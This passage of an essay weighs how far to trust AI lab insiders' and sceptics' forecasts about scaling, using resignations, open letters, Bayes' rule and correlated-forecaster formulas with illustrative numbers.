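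Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he refused, so the reversal doesn't make his refusal less impressive. But it does make his case a weaker test of motivated belief, because if he still has the equity, he has a financial stake in OpenAI, whose valuation has grown more than tenfold since early 2024.

Kokotajlo's refusal is also harder to interpret as evidence about scaling than it looks. An employee who expects scaling to continue should expect her shares to become very valuable, so she would expect to lose more money by giving them up than a doubter would. But someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years may not care much about being rich in ten. The refusal is good evidence that Kokotajlo cared about being free to criticise OpenAI, while the evidence about scaling comes from his later predictions.

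He has continued to predict fast progress. He founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. According to Sobat's 2026 introduction, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive before the end of the decade, and he put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 70%.

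After he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo no longer had a reason to exaggerate to please the company, so strategic optimism on its behalf is a poor explanation for his views. Motivated belief is harder to rule out, because he may still own the shares and he now runs an organisation known for predicting that AGI will come soon. Statements about what "could" happen by a certain date also don't show moderate changes in his confidence.

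### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His first shares would have vested around November, the month Anthropic went public.

Coxon's resignation is more informative than most because of its timing. Anyone who quits gives up future pay, but he could have collected his first shares by working for another two months. If he had a four-year grant worth $4 million (an invented figure) that vested evenly, leaving in September rather than November would have cost him six months' worth of shares, or $500,000. But he still has equity in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he has a financial interest in the industry he comments on.

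Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research at the two companies, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was therefore well placed to judge Sutskever's 2024 claim that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. According to the long Turkish text of his resignation post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that he and his colleagues had watched the progress at first hand and that it wasn't slowing down. He was referring to AI's growing ability to hack computers, transform whole fields and acquire real power, rather than to pre-training in particular.

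His statement counts against the idea that staff talk about rapid progress only to raise the value of their company's shares. It is weaker evidence that progress is rapid, because people who resign over a belief that AI is becoming dangerous will nearly always say that it is improving fast. Otherwise they would have had less reason to leave.

### People who left with doubts

Kokotajlo and Coxon expect fast progress, but Sutskever and LeCun, who also left large AI companies, doubt that bigger models are enough. Sutskever's and LeCun's departures don't fully separate their views from their financial interests, because both men founded companies that would benefit if they were right.

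There may be many more doubters among former employees than the news suggests, because people who leave out of boredom with small improvements seldom write resignation letters that attract a large audience. Suppose 60 people leave the labs in a year, 30 because they think progress is dangerously fast and 30 because they think it is stalling. If ten of the first group and one of the second post about their reasons, readers will hear from ten times as many people who expect fast progress as people who doubt it.

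A fair survey would cover everyone who left a lab in a given year and colleagues hired at the same time who stayed, with the same questions for both groups. It would also have to record who still owned shares. If leavers who had sold all their shares were less confident than those who hadn't, that would suggest motivated belief, though people who doubt the company are also more likely to sell.

### Warnings from people who still have a stake

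Some insiders warn about AI without leaving. A statement against interest, which the speaker stands to lose by making, is more credible than a boast. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply is unlikely to have been marketing.

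Warnings usually claim both that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity and that AI companies can't control it. The first claim suggests that the companies will be very valuable, while the second invites regulation and may put off customers. The part of Hubinger's reply about safety therefore went against Anthropic's interest, but the part about scaling did not.

Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers word their public statements carefully to seem reasonable, and voice their fears about AI only in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how powerful they expect AI to become, which is close to the opposite of strategic optimism. He has worked with some of these people, but he gave no names or examples that an outsider could check.

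*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from lab staff, called for a more controlled pace of development. If it led governments or companies to slow down, the signatories' shares could lose value, so signing appears to go against their financial interests. But adding one signature costs the signer little. Suppose the hypothetical employee with $3.5 million staked on scaling signs a letter with 500 signatures, and the letter raises her chance of losing all that money by one percentage point. The letter costs her $35,000 in expected value, but her own signature accounts for only about $70 of that.

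The risk to her career could be much larger than $70, particularly if she signs by name and her managers disagree. If they agree, the risk may be close to zero. A letter is therefore most informative when many people sign it by name and their employer opposes it. It is weak evidence of what colleagues who didn't sign believe, since they may disagree, fear the consequences or dislike open letters.

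Amodei made a similar appeal in September in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. A lab gives up very little by admitting evaluators compared with slowing down, and the two more demanding proposals depend on agreement from other companies or governments.

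A real slowdown could hurt Anthropic, which has fixed compute commitments and relies on new models for revenue. But if every lab slowed down together, Anthropic's newest models would stay competitive for longer, which would limit the damage. Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, a claim that buyers of AI shares would welcome. Anthropic went public two months later.

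The essay is fairly good evidence that Amodei wants to be seen as cautious, and some evidence that he is. It adds little to what his interviews showed about his confidence in scaling, because its claims about AI's power were never against his interest.

### Warning or advertisement?

Sceptics say these warnings work as advertising, because a product described as dangerous enough to end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Labs may also want regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more than it hurts them. If outside evaluation cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, while a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would pay half of its revenue.

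These motives are plausible for a company and its executives, but they don't explain Coxon's actions well. He gave up the shares that would have let him profit from Anthropic's publicity, and he accused the company of acting irresponsibly. The same motives only partly explain the staff letter, since an engineer who wanted her shares to rise could more easily praise her employer directly than ask it to slow down.

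Anthropic's IPO succeeded ten weeks after Coxon's post, but that doesn't settle the matter. Investors may have bought the shares because they took the warnings as a sign of AI's power, or because they ignored them.

The rules that labs support once a law is close to passing would be better evidence. A company that wants to burden its rivals should favour audits and licences, which large firms can most easily afford, and oppose a limit on the size of training runs, which would restrict the largest firms most. A company that sincerely fears its next model should be willing to accept such a limit, at least if its competitors had to accept it too. Lobbying records would help, because a lab can call for regulation in an essay and privately work against the bill.

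Delaying a finished product without waiting for rivals to do the same also costs a company more than publishing an essay. OpenAI gave up some sales when it slowed its release of Astra in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, which suggests its leaders believed the model was as capable as they said. But the delay was short and drew a lot of attention to a model nobody could buy yet, so a longer delay with less publicity would be more convincing.

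Internal messages could test Coxon's account directly. Lawsuits between AI companies and their founders have already made private facts public, such as Brockman's $30 billion stake. If executives expressed the same fears in messages before a warning, the warning was probably sincere, but if their messages mostly discuss how investors and regulators will react to it, the sceptics have a much stronger case.

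## How far to discount an insider's forecast

Few outsiders will ever read a lab's internal messages, so most must decide how much weight to give an insider's forecast without knowing whether she is sincere. One well-known answer is to stop deferring to insiders altogether.

### The case for ending deference

In a December 2024 essay, Narayanan and colleagues urged journalists, policymakers and the AI community to stop deferring to insiders' predictions, especially about AI's effects on society. They wrote that insiders know little that outsiders don't, have no special expertise in forecasting, have strong commercial reasons to sound confident, and have a poor record. In the same essay, they called it premature to declare the scaling of bigger models dead.

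They estimated that insiders know things a few months before the public at most, and called that lead minor for a three-year forecast. The leads revealed since then have mostly fit that estimate, but even a short lead matters when a lab has found something that changes the trend, as OpenAI had with o1 and Anthropic apparently had with Mythos.

Some people have also predicted AI's development well without secret information. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post forecasting AI up to 2026, in which models wrote "notes to self" before answering and several agents checked one another's work. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he was just thinking through what people could do with the technology that already existed.

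Narayanan and colleagues say that universities have as much expertise as the labs, and that extending a trend line takes little expertise anyway. In LEAP, industry employees gave much the same forecasts as other experts, which supports their view. But knowing the field helped in the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that came true.

Technical expertise probably helps least with questions about money. Narayanan and colleagues called the link between AI's abilities and its economic effects extremely weak, because products and customers take years to catch up. People who forecast 2025's benchmark scores fairly well still misjudged the labs' revenue badly, which supports the claim that the link is weak. But revenue was nearly double the forecast, and a long delay between ability and use would have suggested a shortfall.

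Insiders have strong incentives, but it is less clear how much these distort their forecasts, and the essay's main example is one person, Ilya Sutskever. In experiments, a small stake moved people's judgements by about 0.13 standard deviations, and LEAP's results don't rule out a gap of up to about 0.6 among employees of five leading companies. Chief executives could be further off. But two events in 2026 suggest that incentives don't fully explain insiders' confidence. Anthropic repeated one of its boldest claims in a prospectus that exposed it to lawsuits, and after giving up his Anthropic shares, Jacob Coxon said progress wasn't slowing.

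As evidence of insiders' poor record, the essay cited a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars, which are a different technology. It also suggested a systematic study of insiders' predictions about AI, but none seems to exist yet. Lab leaders have since provided better examples. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, adds Sam Altman's forecast that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce in 2025 to the missed forecasts by Elon Musk and Dario Amodei.

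A poor forecasting record is a reason to stop deferring to insiders only if someone else has a better one. Outside panels have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, so they aren't an obvious replacement. Narayanan and colleagues make a good case against adopting insiders' forecasts wholesale, but don't work out how much weight those forecasts should still get.

### What a predictable statement is worth

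Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, provides a way to calculate it:

new odds = old odds × (chance she says it if it's true / chance she says it if it's false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an insider would say "scaling will continue" with probability 0.95 if that is true and 0.80 if it is false. (All probabilities assigned to speakers in this section are illustrative.) The ratio is about 1.19, so a listener who starts at 50% should move to about 54%. If the same insider says that scaling will not continue, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, and the listener should drop to 20%.

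The listener raises his estimate by 4 points if she is optimistic and lowers it by 30 if she is doubtful. This is fair to her because he expects to hear optimism 87.5% of the time, so the frequent small rises and the rare large falls balance out.

Voters seem to treat newspapers a similar way. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements influence how people vote, but that voters allow for each paper's bias. According to Nieman Lab (2008), Chiang and Knight estimated that the New York Times had a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush in 2000, so its endorsement of Al Gore had little effect. The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore was among the most persuasive because the paper had seemed more likely to endorse Bush.

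A simple limit follows from Bayes' rule:

new probability ≤ old probability / chance of hearing the statement

Before the endorsement, a reader might have thought there was a 50% chance that Gore was the better candidate and a 90% chance that the Times would endorse him. The endorsement should then have raised the first figure to no more than 56%, whatever the newspaper's reasons were.

An insider's predictable statement is still weak evidence for her claim, so a listener who thinks "she would say that, so it's probably false" is making a mistake. The statement counts against the claim only if she would be more likely to make it when the claim is false. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes how rational voters could come to think better of a candidate after hearing something bad about him. Similarly, a lab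 might talk up scaling 60% of the time when progress continues and 90% when its newest model has flopped. A listener who gave continued progress a 50% chance should then lower that to 40% on hearing the lab's optimism. But labs are also optimistic in good times, so this probably isn't the usual pattern.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most attention. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because unexpected advice that goes against her bias alerts a leader to a danger. Examples include Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos wasn't close to replacing its researchers and Amodei's warning that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company.

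### Correcting a date

Nobody knows how large the bias in insiders' forecasts is. If listeners knew its size, they could correct a forecast such as "human-level AI by 2029" before deciding how much weight to give it. For example, if insiders' dates were always four years too early, adding four years would fully correct them.

Suppose an outsider's date is typically wrong by six years. A listener adds four years to an insider's date, but thinks this correction could easily be wrong by three years. The listener should weight each forecast in inverse proportion to its expected squared error, which is 6², or 36, for the outsider. For an insider who is otherwise equally accurate, it is 6² + 3², or 45. The insider should therefore get 36/45, or 80%, of the outsider's weight, a 20% discount. If the correction could easily be wrong by six years, the discount would be 50%.

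Private information can make up for this. If an insider has already seen m months of a forecast covering T months, her advantage exactly cancels her discount when

uncertainty about her bias = outsider's typical error × √(m/T)

An insider with a 2.5-month lead deserves more weight than an outsider on a three-month forecast unless the uncertainty about her bias is at least 91% as large as the outsider's typical error. The threshold drops to 46% for a one-year forecast and 26% for a three-year one. This again assumes that everyone knows the underlying trend. Outsiders should therefore usually trust lab staff more than professors about next quarter's models, but not about models released in 2029.

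Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who faces a similar choice between an adviser who shares his aims but knows less and one who knows more but is biased. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first consult only her, because that keeps her truthful. He replaces her only when her bias grows further. So a moderate bias isn't enough reason to ignore someone who knows more.

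### Why a hundred insiders can count as two

If a hundred lab employees make the same forecast, it's tempting to treat it as a hundred pieces of evidence. But averaging their forecasts removes only the errors that differ between them, and the errors they share remain. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group with correlated errors is worth a smaller number of independent forecasters. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for J equally accurate forecasters when every pair has the same correlation, ρ:

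n = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, n is 100 / 50.5, or about two.

| Forecasters | Worth if correlation is 0.1 | If 0.3 | If 0.5 | If 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 100 insiders provide about as much information as two equally accurate independent forecasters, and another 400 add almost nothing. One outsider who is just as accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the equivalent number from about two to three. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that one more correlated expert contributes "usually very little".

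The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured it for insiders' forecasts about scaling. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts' forecasts of 0.60 among managers and sales staff at Time magazine who predicted its advertising sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economics. But the formula needs correlations between experts' errors, and two perfect forecasters would always agree without sharing any error. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts doesn't predict how well a panel performs, so we can't tell from insiders' agreement alone whether they are right.

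But there are good reasons to expect their errors to be strongly correlated. Broomell and Budescu find that the similarity of experts' opinions depends mainly on how closely related their pieces of information are, and lab staff see many of the same results. They also talk to each other, and *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more alike when they see each other's, which can make the group less accurate. AI assistants could add to the problem because many people can privately consult the same one, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes as a new kind of social influence.

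Outside panels have this weakness too. LEAP's 339 experts mostly read the same public papers, so they are worth far fewer than 339 independent forecasters.

### Testimony and arguments

All these discounts apply to testimony, which a listener accepts because of who is speaking. An argument or a published result is different because other people can check it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs only at night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows it is night has some reason to expect a slippery pavement, but once she knows the sprinkler is on, she learns nothing more about the pavement from the time. Similarly, an expert's belief suggests that good arguments for it exist, but it adds little for someone who has examined the arguments herself.

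An insider's stake in the outcome should lower the weight of their testimony, but it isn't evidence against a result that others have reproduced. Kaplan and colleagues worked at or with OpenAI when they published their scaling law, and some later became very rich because of what followed. Their stake no longer matters to the main finding, because other researchers have trained their own models and confirmed that loss falls predictably as compute grows. (The later Chinchilla laws revised the original advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.) By contrast, only Anthropic can say how much of its merged code Claude writes, so its interest in the answer matters a great deal.

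Insiders often mix testimony about unpublished results with evidence that outsiders can check. Amodei's remark that reinforcement learning scales steadily was testimony, while Khatri and colleagues published measurements.

Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, partly because an expert is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim. But an expert with a stake in the claim may leave that evidence out. For example, a lab could publish 50 genuine, encouraging training runs and never mention 50 disappointing ones. Checking each published run wouldn't reveal the omission. Labs would find it much harder to mislead people this way if they published their predictions before training and then reported every result.

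### The objection to guessing at motives

Accusing people of bias is easy and often misleading. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that anyone can think of a bias to explain either side of an argument. AI enthusiasts may have read too much science fiction, and sceptics may dislike technology. People also notice biases against their own side much more readily than biases in its favour. And the person with most at stake is often the best informed, so critics can call her an expert or an interested party to suit their argument.

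According to the essay, arguments from bias are acceptable in a few cases, including when they tell the listener something surprising, when the bias has been measured, and when there is an unbiased alternative. The case for discounting insiders meets these conditions only partly. Most people already know that chief executives own shares, so pointing it out adds little. LEAP gives a rough upper limit on the bias of ordinary lab staff, but there is no such limit for their leaders. Outside panels are an alternative without the same stakes, but they make errors of their own.

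A dispute over *AI 2027*, the scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, shows how these arguments can go wrong. *AI 2027 Response Followup* argues that the scenario is effectively propaganda for OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. The AI researcher Neel Nanda had objected that most of the scenario's main authors never worked at a frontier lab, that Kokotajlo held similar views before he joined OpenAI, and that he was willing to lose millions of dollars in equity.

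The critic agreed that Kokotajlo was sincere and thought any shares he still owned hardly mattered. On this account, the bias comes mainly from which facts people hear. A company looks for facts that make its technology seem valuable and makes sure everyone hears them, so even people who distrust the company reason from a slanted sample.

This is a plausible way for honest people to become too optimistic. But the critic also says that Kokotajlo's public resignation doesn't weaken the argument, and it's hard to see what he could have done that would. The better criticism, which doesn't depend on motives, is that *AI 2027* assumes that benchmarks measure ability well and that their trends will continue. Readers can examine both assumptions for themselves. The critic admits that the criticism would be basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI.

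Outsiders can also discount a forecast without knowing why the speaker made it. If a hypothetical chief executive has expressed confidence in scaling in 18 of her last 20 interviews, a listener should be about 90% sure she will do so again. Whatever her motives or ability, hearing it can then raise his estimate that scaling will continue from 50% to no more than 56%.

### What sceptics stand to gain

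Prominent sceptics of scaling also have a financial stake in being right. Yann LeCun has founded a company that takes a rival approach. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, co-founded Ndea to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that solve a problem. Investors would have less reason to fund either company if they thought scaling language models was enough.

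These companies are worth far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, but a founder's personal stake could still bias him. Someone who owns a fifth of a $3 billion start-up (invented figures) has $600 million at risk, much more than most lab employees do. Like a lab founder, he has both his shares and his reputation for having chosen the right approach at stake.

LeCun's doubts were more informative while he worked at Meta, because the company was investing heavily in language models and he had little to gain there by criticising them. He already held these views then, so his new company is unlikely to have caused them.

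Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, has criticised language models for years. His stake is mostly in his reputation, because people read him and invite him to speak as a critic. If there is a 95% chance that he would say scaling is failing when it is, and an 80% chance that he would say so when it isn't, another warning from him should raise a listener's estimate that it is failing from 50% to only 54%. If he admitted instead that scaling was working, the estimate should fall from 50% to 20%.

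Academics without much compute have a less obvious interest in the end of scaling. Narayanan and colleagues, themselves academics, described pessimism among researchers outside the big labs, who felt they could do little except wait for the next model. One benefit they saw in an end to scaling was that academics, start-ups and big companies could all compete on fairly equal terms. They had also long warned that scaling faced obstacles, so its failure would have improved their reputation. When they nevertheless cautioned readers against too much pessimism about scaling, they were arguing against their own interest, and they turned out to be right.

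Short sellers have the most direct financial stake. They borrow shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. Like investors who own shares, they reveal most about their beliefs when they place the bet, and afterwards they gain by persuading others. But their losses have no upper limit if the price keeps rising, and they pay to borrow the shares, so they need the price to fall soon. Their bet is about a company's valuation and not necessarily about its technology. A short seller could expect human-level AI by 2030 and still think Anthropic's shares were too expensive.

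Insiders greatly outnumber sceptics and have far more money at stake. Their reputational stakes are closer, because a professor known for one opinion may find it as hard to give up as a chief executive would. The sceptics' errors may be less correlated in some respects, since LeCun, Chollet and Marcus favour different alternatives to scaling, but they all believe that scaling isn't enough.

This doesn't mean that the truth lies halfway between them. Mayraz could cancel out bias by averaging the forecasts of farmers and bakers because he had randomly assigned them equal and opposite stakes, and nobody has done that for AI.

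### Four people make the same forecast

Suppose four people each say that by the end of 2029, AI will do most of the work of a researcher at a frontier lab. Suppose also that each person would either make this forecast or deny it, and that the listener initially gives it a 50% chance of being right. The table compares the four with an equally informed expert who has no stake.

| Speaker | Chance of making the forecast if it's true | If it's false | Listener's estimate after the forecast | After a denial | Independent speakers needed to match the expert |
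|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 0.60 | 0.25 | 71% | 35% | 1 |
| Chief executive raising money | 0.90 | 0.75 | 55% | 29% | 4.8 |
| Anonymous staff researcher | 0.60 | 0.35 | 63% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Former employee without shares | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Investor who already owns shares | 0.85 | 0.65 | 57% | 30% | 3.3 |

The chief executive's forecast is worth least because she would probably make it whether or not it was true. Anonymity removes the staff researcher's reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't affect the beliefs she brought to the lab or any bias from owning shares. The former employee has no shares to bias her, and although her knowledge is becoming outdated, that matters little for a forecast about 2029. But she may have joined the lab because she already believed in scaling. If people know of her only because her resignation made the news, her forecast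 is worth less than the table shows, since former employees with doubts attract less attention.

The investor has reason to persuade others now that she owns the shares. If she had made the same forecast just before buying them with her own money, it would deserve more weight, perhaps as much as the staff researcher's.

These results depend heavily on how likely each person would be to make the forecast if it were false. If that chance is 50% for the chief executive, her forecast should raise the listener's estimate to 64%. If the chance is 85%, her forecast should raise the estimate to only 51%. The results also depend on the listener's starting estimate. A listener who begins at 20% should move to 23% after hearing the chief executive and to 33% after hearing the former employee.

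If all four make the forecast and their errors are independent, the listener's confidence in it should rise from 50% to 84%. But they have probably seen many of the same results and talked to many of the same people. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated forecasters treats the four as about two independent ones. That formula is for numerical estimates, so it applies only roughly here, but by that count the listener's confidence should rise to about 71%, the same as after hearing from the one expert with no stake.
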